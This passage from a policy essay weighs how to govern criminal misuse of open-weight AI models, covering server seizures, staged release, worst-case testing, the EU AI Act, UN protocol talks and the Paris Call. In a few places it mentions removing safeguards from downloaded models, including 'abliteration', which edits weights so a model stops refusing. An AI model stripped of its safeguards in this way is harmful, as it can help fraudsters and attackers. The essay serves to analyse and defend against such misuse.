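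Police in B should copy the servers before switching them off, because the ring may have encrypted the disks and the key may exist only in the running machines' memory. The ring can load another copy of the model elsewhere the same day, but it can't easily replace conversations with victims that it never backed up.

Governments could require hosting companies to check who rents powerful machines. The effect would depend on the model's size, because larger models need more memory. When compressed to half a byte per weight, which is common, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming computer. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes, which normally means renting or buying several specialised chips.

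The fraud ring doesn't need a giant model. If it sends 20 messages a day to each of 300 victims, that makes 6,000 messages a day, or about one every 14 seconds, and a small model on a good home computer can keep up. Identity checks on large rentals of computing power could make it harder to run the most capable models for hacking, but they would barely affect this kind of fraud.

#### A private computer at home

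If the ring moves the model to a flat in state A, no host can see it and no foreign police force can seize it. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, points out that such models can run without an internet connection.

After a model's weights are public, a fraud ring that uses the model still has to send messages, show people a trading site and receive money. Other people can see this activity, and banks and stablecoin issuers can still stop some of the payments.

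Police can also arrest offenders who work from home, though they may have to wait until a suspect leaves country A. The Danish man who made abuse images on his own computer faced charges after he sent them to other people. Someone who shares nothing is much harder to find. Once police have a suspect's computer, saved conversations may be good evidence, but a careful offender won't save them.

Defences that protect victims work the same way against every copy of a model. Messaging companies can look for one account contacting many strangers with similar investment offers, and banks can delay a customer's first large transfer to a new recipient. Deutsche Telekom relied on a similar kind of defence when a variant of the Mirai malware knocked out its routers in November 2016. The routers accepted automatic updates, so the company could repair them quickly without first finding the malware's operator.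 People are harder to protect than routers, but a delayed payment gives a victim time to speak to someone who isn't part of the scam.

### Should developers have to test or delay a release?

Because so many enforcement powers end once a model's weights are published, some researchers want limits before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers release a model only if it passes concrete safety tests, and wait if they can't release it safely. Tse and colleagues likewise suggest stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because account checks and monitoring can't reduce the risk after release.

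A developer should test both the model as released and a copy trained to be as dangerous as a well-resourced offender could make it. Testing only the released model measures safeguards that the offender will remove. According to Tse and colleagues, the gap in dangerous abilities between models with safeguards and models without them grows as models get larger. A refusal in an ordinary test may therefore be especially misleading for the most capable models.

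Developers can also release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first let selected security partners examine the model, then offered access through an API, and published the weights after completing its safety checks. Z.AI helped write the framework that presents this as good practice, so it has a stake in that judgment. Staged release still makes sense, because partners can use the model to find software flaws and have them fixed before criminals get the same help. But the protection lasts only as long as the delay, and may end sooner if another developer publishes a similar model.

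A third option is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes this as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. It could reduce a model's knowledge of biological weapons, for instance, although a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. It can do little about romance scams, because a useful chatbot needs to learn from friendly conversation.

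#### How much risk does another release add?

Opponents of strict limits ask developers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If three similar models are already public, holding back a fourth may protect nobody. The benefits of releasing it are more certain. Companies can run it on their own computers without sending confidential data to a provider, researchers can examine how it works internally, and defenders can adapt it to find flaws in their systems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

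OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b can support both sides of the debate over releasing model weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before its release in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical biological work. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well, so the release added little to what people could already download. But the results also showed that downloadable models had almost caught up with the best closed model on this test, which is alarming if the ability itself is dangerous.

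Marginal risk can also mislead when developers compare each release only with the one before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a large one. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 percent, the total increase would be 63 percent, yet every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the abilities of public models at the start of the year, would avoid this.

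There is still little evidence that altered models have caused actual harm. WYSU found mostly anecdotes, including one about a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an altered model to research a bombing. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face show that people want them, but some of that demand comes from novelists and security researchers. The lack of documented attacks isn't very reassuring, because such attacks are so hard to observe.

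Whether to restrict a model's release should depend on the crime it could enable. Fraudsters already have cheap access to hosted models, and a year-old open model can write their messages, so holding back a new one would do little to protect their victims. Holding back a model that is much better than existing ones at finding unknown software flaws would do more, because it would give defenders valuable months before criminals get it. Compulsory worst-case testing and staged release seem justified for the few models near the frontier in hacking or biology. Applying the same rules to every small model would heavily burden lawful users for little benefit.

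Voluntary testing probably won't be enough for those few models. Casper and colleagues note that companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. A developer that delays also risks losing users to a rival. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adds that existing tests don't yet give developers enough confidence to justify holding a model back. That is a good reason to improve the tests but a poor reason to release a model before they improve, because a mistaken delay is easy to reverse.

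### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest Wave of Obligations Under the EU AI Act Take Effect*, 2025). The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, examine a model and order a developer to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

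Developers normally have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those that release a model under an open licence are exempt from the documentation duty, according to AI Tech Connect's *What changes on 2 August 2026*. They lose this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical incidents among the dangers that developers of such models must address. These developers must also test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

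The EU therefore regulates the most capable open-weight models before release without banning them. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, according to Compliance Hub. A withdrawal order could make a developer stop offering the weights, but it would not delete the copy on the fraud ring's server. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that the Commission's AI Office intends to keep relying mainly on discussions with companies. For open-weight models, those discussions need to happen before the developer publishes the weights.

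Someone who alters a model can become legally responsible for the new version if the changes significantly affect its abilities or risks. This rule may matter to a company that sells modified models, but it won't deter a fraud ring whose members already face prison if caught. *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (Fiorinelli and Zucca, 2025) argued that neither EU cybercrime law nor the AI Act directly dealt with criminal misuse of generative AI.

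The EU has since filled part of that gap. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, according to the European Commission. A service that sells such images clearly falls within the ban's subject matter. The ban's effect on someone who publishes only weights is less certain, because the AI Act distinguishes a model from the finished system that people build around it.

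China's national cybersecurity standards committee has issued guidance on open models. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about their security responsibilities. Such rules could improve the conduct of companies that want to stay on good terms with regulators, but they give a foreign victim's government no way to enforce them.

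The EU's fines have a similar limit. They are a serious threat to a developer that sells services in Europe, but much less of a threat to one with no European staff, assets or customers. Europeans may still be able to download that developer's weights from a site in another country.

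## Would a new treaty or body for AI misuse do better?

The EU can fine AI companies that do business in Europe, but a developer elsewhere answers mainly to its own government. That is the best reason for an international agreement on AI misuse. But a universal treaty would probably take too long, and some governments would try to use it to punish speech. In the next few years, police and companies can achieve more by expanding the joint operations they already run. The most useful new agreement would be a small one on testing powerful open-weight models, and it would have to include the United States and China.

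Governments could add AI to an existing treaty, form a group of willing countries, expand police cooperation without a treaty, or negotiate a new treaty open to all countries.

| Design | Example | Speed | New offences | Rights safeguards | Do the US and China both take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol or guidance under an existing treaty | Budapest's second protocol | Guidance is quick, protocols take years | Narrow under Budapest, possibly very broad under the UN Convention | Stronger under Budapest | No |
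| Club of willing states | Counter Ransomware Initiative | Weeks or months for a declaration | Usually none | Depend on the members | Not so far |
| Network of police and companies | Operation Morpheus | Can start under existing law | None | Each country's own, with little outside scrutiny | Case by case |
| New universal treaty | UN Convention | Five years from mandate to adoption | Probably broad or vague | Probably weak, since repressive governments help write them | Possibly |

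### The protocol that Russia wants

According to UNODC, the committee that drafted the UN Convention also has a mandate to negotiate a protocol (a supplementary treaty) on matters such as "additional criminal offences as appropriate". The committee's next session is scheduled for 18 to 29 January 2027 (Austrian Parliament, *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session*, 2026). Early in 2026, Tennant expected talks on a protocol to wait until governments had settled the rules on outside participation. Governments still haven't settled those rules, but they are already submitting proposals.

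Russia wants the protocol because it didn't get the treaty it asked for. In August 2024 the Russian Federation (2024) complained to the committee that the draft left out what it considered the most dangerous crimes, above all terrorist and extremist ones. According to Meduza, Russia had sought offences including "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities". The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes 'dissemination of false information'* describes an offence that China wanted and also failed to get.

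Both countries are now trying again, this time with proposals that mention AI. Anjum and Abdalla report that Russia's draft of June 2026 covers the criminal use of AI and many other offences, including extremism, public disorder, arms and drug trafficking, and offences involving historical content. A catch-all clause covers other intentional unlawful acts that are committed through computer systems and cause substantial harm. In July, an official at Russia's prosecutor general's office called for AI definitions in the convention, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

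China's proposal of August 2026 would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. It could also make companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using those services. That standard is much lower than the one for the treaty's existing offence of supplying hacking tools, which requires the supplier to intend a crime. If "technical support" included publishing a model, a developer could be liable after reading news reports about its misuse. Chinese companies would be among the first at risk, so China may not intend the clause to apply that broadly.

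A speech offence in a protocol would take away one of the grounds its members have for refusing to hand over evidence. Suppose a journalist flees to another country after publishing an AI-made cartoon of a corrupt minister, and her old government accuses her of the crime of spreading false information. If that crime carries at least four years in prison, the government can already use the UN Convention to ask for her chatbot conversations. Her new country can refuse because the cartoon is legal there. But if both countries have joined a protocol with China's offence, both have to punish such conduct, and the new country can no longer refuse for that reason. It could still refuse because the case is political, but only if it wanted to protect her.

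Other governments are more cautious. The United States called the talks premature because the main treaty isn't in force, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador support a protocol but want to limit its scope. Anjum and Abdalla write that the EU wants any new offences to be narrow and specific to cybercrime, and that Norway opposes offences where the use of technology doesn't materially change the crime. The United Kingdom would first ask whether the convention is insufficient and then whether other international agreements leave a real gap.

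The British test is a good one for AI. The convention's offences don't depend on a particular technology, so they still cover fraud when a chatbot writes the messages. The case is better for an offence of supplying models adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, because the treaty's rule on criminal tools doesn't cover such models. Requiring AI providers to preserve records on request could also help if the rule settled whether they count as service providers. Neither addition needs a clause on false information.

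It is reasonable to fear that the protocol will widen to speech offences, but it may not. Russia and China failed to get these offences into the main treaty, and the same opponents will be at the talks in January. A protocol also binds only the states that join it, so Norway could stay out. That would protect people in Norway, but not an exile living in a country that joined. CADE's *Global Network Initiative calls for stronger human rights safeguards* reports that the Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and rights groups, wants the talks to strengthen protections instead of adding crimes.

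### Guidance instead of new law

The Budapest Convention offers a quicker way to adapt an old treaty. Its members' committee publishes guidance notes on how the 2001 text applies to newer problems, such as botnets. These notes don't need ratification, whereas the convention's Second Additional Protocol does and is still not in force more than four years after it opened for signature.

A guidance note on AI could clarify when an altered model counts as a tool "adapted primarily" for hacking, whether a hosted AI service is a service provider, and what a prosecutor should ask an AI company to preserve. National courts may otherwise decide these questions differently. But a note can't create an offence, and it would have little influence in China, which is outside the convention.

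The Council of Europe has also produced a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention of September 2024. Rice and Lindsey Curtet call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI and say it aims to prevent harm, ensure fairness and uphold human dignity. Those aims concern the responsible development and use of AI, so they are of limited help to a detective who needs a suspect's records. Rice and Lindsey Curtet also recommend that AI rules have expiry dates and compulsory reviews. Guidance notes suit that advice because a committee can revise a note far more easily than governments can amend a treaty.

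### The Paris Call and other clubs

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had ten companies and six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer listed one of the companies, Sakana AI. The other nine were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

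The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). No Chinese developer is on either list, so the declaration leaves out Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, whose open-weight models people use worldwide.

The signatories promise to develop common methods for evaluating the most advanced models and to publish results that aren't sensitive. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", which excludes every copy that someone else has downloaded. The declaration acknowledges the risk that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models, and calls for addressing it without losing the benefits of open release. It mentions "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing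 requests, but sets no condition that developers must meet before publishing weights.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth. The complaint is right about enforcement, because the Call creates no offences and gives the police no new way to get evidence. Its most promising part for addressing misuse concerns warnings. Governments and companies agreed that it is valuable to classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about serious ones, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Hugging Face's signature is also useful, because the site hosts thousands of altered models and the other signatories could ask it to remove those that publishers advertise for crime.

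The International Counter Ransomware Initiative is an older club of this kind. The United States led its creation in 2021, and it grew to more than 50 states, according to The Cipher Brief. Its membership alone doesn't show that it prevented attacks, and although ransom payments fell in 2024, nobody can separate the initiative's effect from the effects of police operations and better backups. A club like this can grow quickly and bring officials into regular contact, but a government that shelters ransomware groups can ignore it.

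### Can countries enforce rules by reviewing each other?

Members of a treaty or club can inspect each other's performance through peer review. The Budapest Convention's committee has done this for evidence requests. Its reviews identified the right problems but did not solve them, since most EU judicial authorities still complain that help from countries outside the EU is slow.

The UN's record is worse. Tennant's organisation thinks the review system for the UN treaty on organised crime is failing, largely because governments exclude outsiders from the working groups. Funding is also short, and governments now meet outside observers only online. The UN Convention against Cybercrime also provides for periodic reviews, according to Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention*, but its members have not yet decided how these will work. If they copy the organised-crime treaty, governments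 will mostly review each other in private.

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, is a tougher model. It has countries assess each other's laws and how well they apply them, then publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, which can include countries that never joined. Banks treat business with a listed country as riskier, so a government has a financial reason to fix its laws.

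For AI misuse, reviewers could check whether a country's contact point answers urgent requests at night, whether the country has banned generators of child abuse images, and whether its developers test their most capable models before publishing the weights. Countries could publish the answers without waiting for a new treaty.

It would be harder to attach consequences to a bad review. The Task Force's lists work because most large sums pass through banks, which can refuse or delay them. A model file can reach a user without passing through any company that would act on the list. Governments could instead restrict a listed country's access to advanced chips or rented computing power, but this would hurt its universities and hospitals as well as careless developers. Poorer countries would also have good reason to object if they had no part in setting the standards. Public reviews are still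 worth having for police cooperation, where embarrassment may be enough to make a government staff its contact point.

### Networks without a treaty

Police don't need a new treaty to plan operations together. Officers from different countries already work together in the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce at Europol's headquarters in The Hague. In Operation Morpheus, police and companies used existing laws to shut down most of the servers they targeted for running pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. Each country acted only on its own territory, so the operation didn't require every country to agree on what counts as a crime.

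Such operations can be slow, and Operation Morpheus took more than two and a half years to prepare. Officers also can't make up for a missing law, as Operation Cumberland showed. But a network does let countries cooperate on one case without agreeing on anything else. Russia, for instance, has never joined the Budapest Convention, but it arrested REvil suspects using American information. The invasion of Ukraine then ended that cooperation, and a network can't compel countries to cooperate.

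AI companies have started to form their own network by sharing leads with each other and with messaging companies. A permanent desk with staff from AI companies, messaging companies, banks and police could make this routine. If one provider recognised the fraud ring's investment pitch, the desk could ask the others whether they had seen it, ask the provider's country to have the records preserved, and warn the banks that were receiving victims' money. Information from the banks and messaging companies would still be useful if the ring switched to a downloaded model.

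The desk would need protection against abuse, because judges and central authorities review formal requests but often don't review informal sharing. A government could describe a critic as a scammer and ask a friendly company for his details. One safeguard would be to let the desk share only warnings about methods, payment accounts and domain names, and to require a legal order for conversations or a user's identity. The desk should also publish how many requests it received from each country and how many it refused. With those safeguards, this design seems the best of the four for ordinary fraud and hacking.

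### Guterres's call for a global framework

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted credible, independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The summit also called for more investment in AI in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

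The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards needed against those risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which earned public trust because their makers were held to account. His plan is mainly about developers, so it could reduce the number of dangerous models that criminals can download, but states would still need the cybercrime treaties to get evidence and extradite suspects.

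A year may be enough for a political declaration but is very unlikely to be enough for a treaty. The UN Convention was adopted five years after the vote to start work on it. At the same pace, an AI treaty begun in December 2026 would be ready for adoption in December 2031. If open-weight models keep matching closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months, people would by then have been able to download models as good at hacking as today's best for about four years.

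The best argument for a universal treaty is that open weights spread from the least careful country to all the others. If nine governments require strict tests and a tenth requires none, a developer in the tenth can publish a dangerous model and criminals in the other nine can use it the same day. Hosted models pose less of this problem because the provider can still close accounts. A universal treaty would also give a say to countries that suffer from AI-assisted fraud but have no large AI company. Many of them resent being asked to accept rules that richer countries wrote.

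The best argument against a new treaty or body is that so many governments would struggle to agree on a good one. The states that most want new AI offences include some that want to punish speech, and a consensus rule lets a single objector weaken almost any other proposal. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva tried to start negotiations on AI weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no clear content or legal status. Weapons are a more sensitive subject than fraud, but governments have had similar trouble agreeing on who may attend the conference that will oversee the UN Convention.

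The major powers also want different things. TASS's *Russia interested to reach agreements in AI sphere with partners* reports Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov as saying that Russia wants agreements on AI regulation like the UN Convention. A position paper described by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses each country's right to choose its own path in AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Donald Trump signed up leading American executives to an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. A treaty acceptable to all three governments would probably require little of developers.

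The argument against a universal treaty is stronger, because solving the problem of the least careful country at present requires agreement only among the few countries whose companies can train the most capable models, above all the United States and China. They could agree that their developers will test such models for hacking and biological abilities, with the safeguards removed, and delay publishing the weights if the tests find dangerous abilities. The agreement wouldn't need to create any criminal offences, so it would give governments no new excuse to prosecute speech. More countries would have to join as their companies caught up.

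China and the United States distrust each other, and both governments want their own companies to lead in AI. But criminals could use a model from either country to attack banks and hospitals in both. Open weights would make part of an agreement between the two countries unusually easy to check, because any government can download and test a published model. Testing couldn't reverse a release that broke the agreement, but it would make the violation hard to hide.
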